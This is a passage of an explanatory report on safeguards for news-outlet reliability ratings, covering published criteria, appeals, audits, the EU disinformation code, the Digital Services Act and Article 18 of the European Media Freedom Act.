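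Government support for raters and government restrictions on them can harm the press in similar ways. Funding may make a rater's judgments seem more authoritative and give it a reason to treat the government's critics harshly. Restricting a rater's customers also puts pressure on other raters. The FTC's orders and the government's payments to raters are documented, but these cases have not established that either changed an outlet's score.

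## Safeguards and rules for rating systems

Lawsuits usually begin after an outlet or a rater has lost money. Raters, developers and the companies that use labels can prevent some of this harm. European law and a European industry code already contain several of the necessary safeguards, though often in a weak form.

### Published criteria and evidence

One safeguard is for raters to publish their criteria, the evidence behind each rating and the names of the people responsible. An anonymous group like PropOrNot could not meet this standard. A rater could still widen its definition of disinformation, but the change would be public.

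The Transparency Centre's *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) lists voluntary commitments for technology companies, raters, fact-checkers and advertisers in the European Union. Raters that sign the relevant part must apply "fully disclosed criteria equally to all sources" and say who assessed each one. NewsGuard signed in 2022. For rating software, the equivalent of publishing criteria is releasing the seed labels, the formula and the cutoff so that an outsider can repeat the calculation.

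The main drawback of publishing criteria is that manipulators also learn what to fake. Suppose a site publishes false stories and gathers information irresponsibly, but passes NewsGuard's criteria on corrections, opinion and headlines. Without any of the four disclosures, it scores 35. Its owner can see from the published weights that naming the people in charge, the backers and the writers, and labelling the advertisements, would raise the score to 60. That is just enough to avoid the "unreliable" label, if the rater believes the disclosures.

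Honest outlets use the same information to improve. According to the Washington Examiner's *Only transparent, apolitical ratings for news publishers can be trusted*, an opinion article that makes NewsGuard's case, more than a quarter of the sites the company has rated have improved their practices. That figure doesn't show how many became more accurate and how many only added a staff page.

Keeping rating criteria secret would probably hurt honest outlets more than dishonest ones. A propagandist with a hundred sites could change a different feature on each and see which labels improve, while a local newspaper with one site could not tell why it had received a poor rating.

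A better compromise is for raters to publish their requirements but not exactly how they will check them. The code takes a similar approach to the abuse of tools that let users report false content. Platforms must describe their general defences but leave out details that would help abusers. A rater could likewise announce that ownership statements must be true without revealing which company records it will search or which articles it will sample.

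This compromise doesn't work for the link rule that Burdisso and colleagues tested, because the same formula sets the criterion and checks whether a site meets it, so anyone who reads it knows which links to buy. Developers of such software need other defences, such as a wider margin around the cutoff or a human review before the label takes effect.

### Notice, reply and appeal

Before publishing a low rating, a rater should notify the outlet and consider its reply. The rater should also show that reply to readers and correct any mistakes. These steps catch honest errors and give an outlet rated on manipulated data a chance to expose the manipulation.

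The code requires all of these steps from raters that sign up to them. According to NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026), the company accepted every measure relevant to its services. The code also asks raters to count how often a hearing changes an "untrustworthy" rating to a "trustworthy" one. A count near zero could mean that the first drafts were accurate or that the hearings were a formality, so an auditor would need to read some of the exchanges. The code doesn't require an outside party to decide the complaint.

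Some publishers feel pressured when a rater asks them for comment. The California Globe, a news site that questioned lockdowns and mask rules, writes that NewsGuard wanted it to "grovel" and to correct or retract articles it still considers right. This is only the Globe's side of the exchange. A rater can reduce such pressure by making clear that a publisher may dispute a finding without changing the article.

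An automated label needs a notice that gives the specific reasons for a low score. For the local newspaper whose score two hostile sites lowered to −0.20, a useful notice would name those sites and show that their links subtracted 0.24. The editor could then reply that the newspaper had no connection to them.

The cost of letting outlets reply before their labels change is mostly staff time, and it grows with the number of outlets the software flags. A dishonest site also keeps its old label while the rater waits for a reply. The rater could limit this problem by setting a deadline for replies and showing "under review" in the meantime.

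Schlichtkrull will remove an example from his dataset of media background checks if someone who appears in the dataset, such as an outlet's owner, asks him to. This policy protects people from unfair descriptions, but a propagandist could use it to remove a fair one, and it doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

### Dated and versioned scores

Every score should show its review date and method version, and the rater should archive old versions. Users can then recognise an outdated rating, like the 2018 score for the *Daily Mail* still in circulation in 2024. Researchers can also tell whether an outlet's score changed because its journalism changed or because the rater moved a cutoff.

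Version 1.0 of CRED-1, a list of 2,672 domains by Loth and colleagues, reflects their source data as of February 2026. They also publish checksums, which are short codes computed from the files. If someone alters even one entry in a copy, its checksum no longer matches the published one. Checksums can therefore expose tampering after publication, but they can't detect an entry that was already wrong.

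A ratings file can contain labels that are older than the file's date suggests. CRED-1 merges Iffy.news with the older OpenSources list and uses the lower category when the two disagree about a domain. A site labeled "fake" in OpenSources but now "mixed" in Iffy.news would therefore remain "fake" in CRED-1, and the largest part of its score would start from 0 instead of 0.5. Only 193 domains appear in both lists, so few can be affected. But the compact version that browser extensions would use has no date for each label, so readers would have no way to notice an outdated one.

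Adding dates to labels takes almost no effort. An archive can disadvantage outlets that have improved, because it preserves their old bad ratings. Expiry dates would help, because software could then stop using labels that nobody had renewed.

### An "unknown" label

When a rater has little evidence about a source, it should report that instead of guessing. This protects new and local outlets from getting bad labels by mistake and stops propagandists from getting good labels based on little evidence.

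Loth and colleagues tell users to treat any domain missing from CRED-1 as "neutral/unknown", not as reliable. Developers of software that calculates scores could also treat scores near the cutoff as unknown. If the link rule labelled a site only when its score was above +0.05 or below −0.05, and γ were 0.4, one link from a reliable site would no longer be enough to give an unrated propaganda site a good label. More than 12.5% of all the links from a site with a score of 1 would have to point to the propaganda site, because 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05.

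The margin also helps the local newspaper with a score of +0.04, but less. To give the newspaper a bad label, an attacker with one unreliable site would have to send it more than 22.5% of that site's links, up from slightly more than 10% without the margin. The two hostile sites that each sent the newspaper 30% of their links would still succeed.

Written background checks can express doubt more precisely. Nichols and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini commented on the significance of its evidence in 8 of 27 checks, while three other models did so in 2 of 81 combined. In one check, GPT-5-mini wrote that a list of Democratic candidates and their endorsers did not prove that the outlet itself had endorsed anyone. The researchers warn, however, that such comments may steer readers' judgment. GPT-5-mini's checks were also longer, with a median of 458 words, compared with 194 to 268 for the other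 models.

An "unknown" label doesn't help an outlet if customers treat it as a bad rating, as advertisers do when they use lists of approved sites. Raters should therefore also report how many outlets they have left unrated in each country and language, so that customers know which groups of outlets an approved list leaves out.

### Independent audits

An auditor with no stake in the ratings should re-rate a random sample of outlets without seeing the old labels or, where possible, the outlets' names. Comparing the two sets of labels would expose errors in the seed labels and help estimate how often the software flags outlets wrongly.

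The sample has to be fairly large. If the true false flag rate is about 5%, an auditor who wants to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, needs a number of reliable outlets equal to:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

One person working at the pace of NewsGuard's analysts would need about eight months to review that many outlets. The rate could also be much higher among small outlets, conservative outlets or outlets in other languages than it is overall, so each group would need its own sample of similar size.

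The code requires raters that sign this part to allow independent audits, but it doesn't require anyone to carry them out. Outside researchers have done some of this work, including a study of NewsGuard that the Complexity Science Hub announced. That study attributes low scores to missing editorial practices, but an audit of accuracy would also have to check a sample of the sites' stories.

### Several raters, chosen by the reader

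If readers can choose among several raters, or combine their ratings, no single company or government decides which label everyone sees for an outlet. This limits the damage from a rater that is biased or controlled by outside interests.

Combining raters can also reduce errors. Suppose each of three raters flags 80% of unreliable outlets and wrongly flags 5% of reliable ones, and a browser shows a warning only if at least two agree. If their errors are unrelated, the browser will warn about 90% of unreliable outlets and 0.7% of reliable ones. If all three copy the same seed labels, the figures stay at 80% and 5%. The benefit depends on how independent the raters are, which many users would be unable to judge.

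People who can choose their own rater may also pick one that favors the outlets they already like. Most people leave default settings alone, so the company that sets the default would keep much of the power over which ratings people see.

Under the EU's disinformation code, platforms should let users see trust ratings from independent organisations. They should also either let users choose to have such ratings used in their recommendations or feed the ratings into the recommendation system themselves, so a platform can satisfy this measure without giving users any choice. *EU Disinformation Code*, an assessment of the 2022 version by the campaign group Avaaz, reports that almost all the large platforms refused to show users such ratings straight away.

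### No automatic penalties

Under this rule, a company may use a label to decide which outlets to examine, but a person has to look at other evidence before the company removes, demotes or stops paying an outlet. The accurate exile site that scores 57.5 would probably pass that review.

A propaganda network can open new sites faster than people can review them one by one. A sensible exception to individual review would let a reviewer establish once that the same operator controls a group of sites, then apply the decision to the whole group. The operator could still appeal, and an outlet wrongly placed in the group could show that it was independent.

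Current practice often does the opposite. The code encourages platforms to make authoritative information more prominent and to act against sites that persistently break the platforms' rules on harmful false information. These measures require clear methods and proportionate policies, but they don't require a human to review each outlet.

### What the builders say about misuse

Several research teams have published warnings with their tools. Schlichtkrull, whose warning is the strictest, advises against using his data or models for automated content moderation. He adds that biased estimates of trustworthiness can do harm even when software only uses them to rank evidence.

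Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that compiling public information about outlets in MEDIAREF may raise "dual-use concerns". They ask for human oversight and say nobody should treat the generated checks as definitive judgments, especially where the stakes are high.

Loth and colleagues describe their scores as "one signal among many". Yet they also recommend CRED-1 as a practical resource for content moderation tools and as "ground truth" for research, meaning the answers others use to test their software. A moderator could follow the warning by combining the scores with other evidence, but a developer who uses them as ground truth assumes they are correct without weighing other evidence.

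Burdisso and colleagues claim that their scores are robust to content bias, but they also warn that the scores rest on labels that mainly capture factual reporting. With the paper, they released scores for all 17,057 sites in their graph. Only 2,117 of those sites have a human label in their data, so for about 88% of the sites, users can't compare the score with a human rating from the same dataset.

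Releasing the full list lets outlets look themselves up and outsiders search for errors. But an advertiser could also copy the list into an exclusion tool in an afternoon, without the warning.

Such warnings generally don't bind anyone, because a person who downloads a file has not agreed to the ethics section of a paper. Licences can bind users, but the licences for these datasets don't contain the warnings. Schlichtkrull's data carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A government office that used the data to block websites would go against his warning but might well comply with the licence. CRED-1's licence also allows commercial use, as long as the user credits the source.

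A developer who wants an enforceable rule could write it into the licence or release the data only to people who sign a contract. NewsGuard already uses contract terms to limit how many of its ratings researchers may publish. But restricted data are harder for outsiders to check, and a university developer is unlikely to sue a large company over a breach. Even an unenforceable warning could help a publisher challenge an automatic penalty, because the publisher could point out that the tool's developer had advised against such penalties.

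### The Digital Services Act and its code

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they pose, which can include disinformation, and take measures to reduce them.

The disinformation code is older than this duty but now supports it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the code became part of the DSA's framework on July 1, 2025. It remains voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether the very large platforms and search engines that signed it have kept their commitments. Regulators can also use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a company has done enough about systemic risks. In March 2026 the platforms published their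 first reports under the new arrangement, covering July to December 2025.

A company can avoid much of this by withdrawing from the code or committing to fewer parts of it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* notes that any signatory may withdraw. X left in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. Others stayed but dropped parts of the code. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, reports that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn had abandoned the chapter on fact-checking, and that TikTok had made its commitment conditional on what other platforms did. Companies can drop the commitments on source ratings, which are in a different chapter, in the same way.

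The code gives people a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform labels or demotes their content for breaking its rules on harmful false information. This right would not clearly cover an outlet that loses readers because an outside rater scored it low, since the outlet may not have broken the platform's rules.

Raters also help to shape the code. Breton (2024), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that NewsGuard takes part in the taskforce set up to adapt the code over time. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in how the code changes. In a statement on the 2022 revision, the company said the code holds platforms accountable for removing advertising from disinformation sites "by using trustworthiness indicators like NewsGuard". In the United States, by contrast, the FTC's orders stop large advertising agencies from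 choosing such lists on their own initiative.

### Notice for media under the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union adopted the European Media Freedom Act in 2024, partly to protect news outlets from arbitrary decisions by platforms. Article 18 lets an outlet declare to a very large platform that it is a genuine media service. A platform that accepts the declaration must explain its reasons and give the outlet 24 hours to reply before it suspends the outlet's content or reduces its visibility for breaking the platform's terms. The period can be shorter in a crisis.

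The platform may still restrict the outlet after considering its reply, but it must handle the outlet's complaints as a priority. If it keeps restricting the outlet without good grounds, the outlet can demand talks and then ask the European Board for Media Services for an opinion. Each year the platform must publish how often it restricted declared media and how many declarations it rejected, with its reasons.

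These rules protect an outlet from some consequences of a bad reliability label, but they do not stop a platform from applying one. The act's introduction says that labelling in line with a platform's terms and EU law does not count as restricting visibility. A platform could therefore put a warning beside every story from a newspaper without giving the 24-hour notice.

Demotion based on a label might also be exempt from the notice rule. Article 18 makes an exception when a platform restricts content to meet its DSA duties on systemic risks, and the code, which counts as a benchmark for those duties, suggests using source ratings in recommendations. A platform that demoted a low-rated newspaper could argue that it was reducing the risk of disinformation and did not have to warn the newspaper. The newspaper could reply that such a broad reading would leave Article 18 with little effect, and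 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Article 18 also applies only to very large platforms, so it does not cover search engines, which the DSA treats separately. It does not require advertisers to notify an outlet when they stop buying space.

Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections* reports that in February 2026, six months after Article 18 took effect, the European Broadcasting Union complained that major platforms were still delaying compliance. In April, the Media Board (2026) welcomed new Commission guidelines and called the declaration system a key condition for Article 18's protection.

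### How a propagandist might obtain media status

*Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (European Commission, 2026) recommends a simple form with checkboxes. Supporting documents are optional, and a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking them. The table shows how a propaganda site that hides its backers might try to meet each condition.

| The outlet declares that it | A propagandist could | The main obstacle |
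|---|---|---|
| Is a media service provider | Publish a regular supply of news | Platforms can consult public media databases |
| Discloses its ownership | Name a front company | Ownership databases may reveal the real owner |
| Is editorially independent of governments and parties | Deny any connection | Fact-checkers or regulators may have evidence of control |
| Answers to a media regulator or a recognised press body | Join a body that checks little | The platform must ask the body if membership is in doubt |
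| Subjects AI-generated content to human review or editorial control | Appoint an editor who approves everything | Outsiders can rarely disprove it |

The guidelines also say that a platform should decide whether to grant an outlet media status on the declared conditions alone, not on whether the outlet's content complies with the platform's terms. A record of false stories is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse. This may help propagandists, but if platforms could refuse media status because they disliked an outlet's content, they could deny protection to the outlets most likely to need it.

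The law relies on outsiders to catch false declarations. Platforms must publish the declarations, so fact-checkers and other civil society groups can examine them and report problems. The guidelines advise platforms to confirm such reports with the relevant regulator or press body before acting, which gives legitimate outlets some protection from organised campaigns of false reports. *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the same confirmation process for cases where a platform doubts that an outlet answers to a regulator or press body.

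A regulator's confirmation is least reliable when it concerns a news outlet's independence. A regulator can easily check whether it supervises a broadcaster, but it may have no evidence of who gives the editor instructions. A regulator under political control could also confirm that a government-controlled outlet is independent. For media from outside the EU, the European Media Freedom Act tells the European Board for Media Services to develop criteria for national regulators to use. These could cover ownership, financing and editorial independence. If regulators from at least two member states request it, the board must also coordinate action against foreign media that pose a serious risk to public security.

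A propagandist whose declaration a platform accepts would gain advance warning of restrictions and faster handling of complaints. Acceptance is not an official finding that the site is reliable, but others may treat it as one. The guidelines ask platforms to publish declarations in a machine-readable format, so a developer could easily add "accepted media status" to the features that software uses to predict reliability. The site's own declaration would then improve its reliability label. This misuse is possible but has not been documented.

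### Certification and private validators

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) offers stronger evidence than a checkbox. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started it to create a common standard for transparency, independence and ethics in news. JTI argues that neither public authorities nor platforms should define what counts as journalism.

Under the Journalism Trust Initiative's standard, an outlet first assesses itself and publishes the results in a transparency report. It can then choose to pay an external company to audit them, but few outlets have done so. According to the initiative's figures, more than 2,500 outlets in 131 countries used the standard, 860 had published a report, and 140 (fewer than 6% of users) had passed an audit. In a later count, the totals were 2,600 organisations and more than 900 reports.

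A platform or rater that gives credit for the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) needs to distinguish among outlets that have only registered, those that have also completed a self-assessment, and those that have passed an external audit. A propagandist could register and write a flattering self-assessment, but an auditor would at least compare its claims with how the newsroom works. Even an audit mainly covers procedures, so a certified outlet can still publish a false story.

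The cost of an audit could favour large outlets. Reporters Without Borders' *Czech Radio becomes 13th public broadcaster to receive Journalism Trust Initiative certification* (2025) appears alongside an offer of grants, partly funded by the EU, to help outlets pay for an audit. Certification is also voluntary, so it can identify outlets that have passed but provides no information about those that never applied. An advertiser that bought space only from certified outlets would exclude thousands of honest newspapers.

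The introduction to the Media Freedom Act names JTI's machine-readable standard as information platforms should use, where relevant, to check declarations. The Commission's guidelines are vaguer and refer only to standards developed by the industry and other codes of conduct.

NewsGuard's place in this system is less certain. The act lets professional organisations report doubtful declarations if they assess media "on the basis of standards agreed with the media industry". NewsGuard may not qualify, because it wrote its own criteria and the guidelines' examples are non-profit groups and fact-checking networks. The company could still send a platform evidence that a site's declared owner is a front. A low NewsGuard score would not be enough to discredit a declaration, because a site can fail NewsGuard's criteria and still meet every condition for media status.
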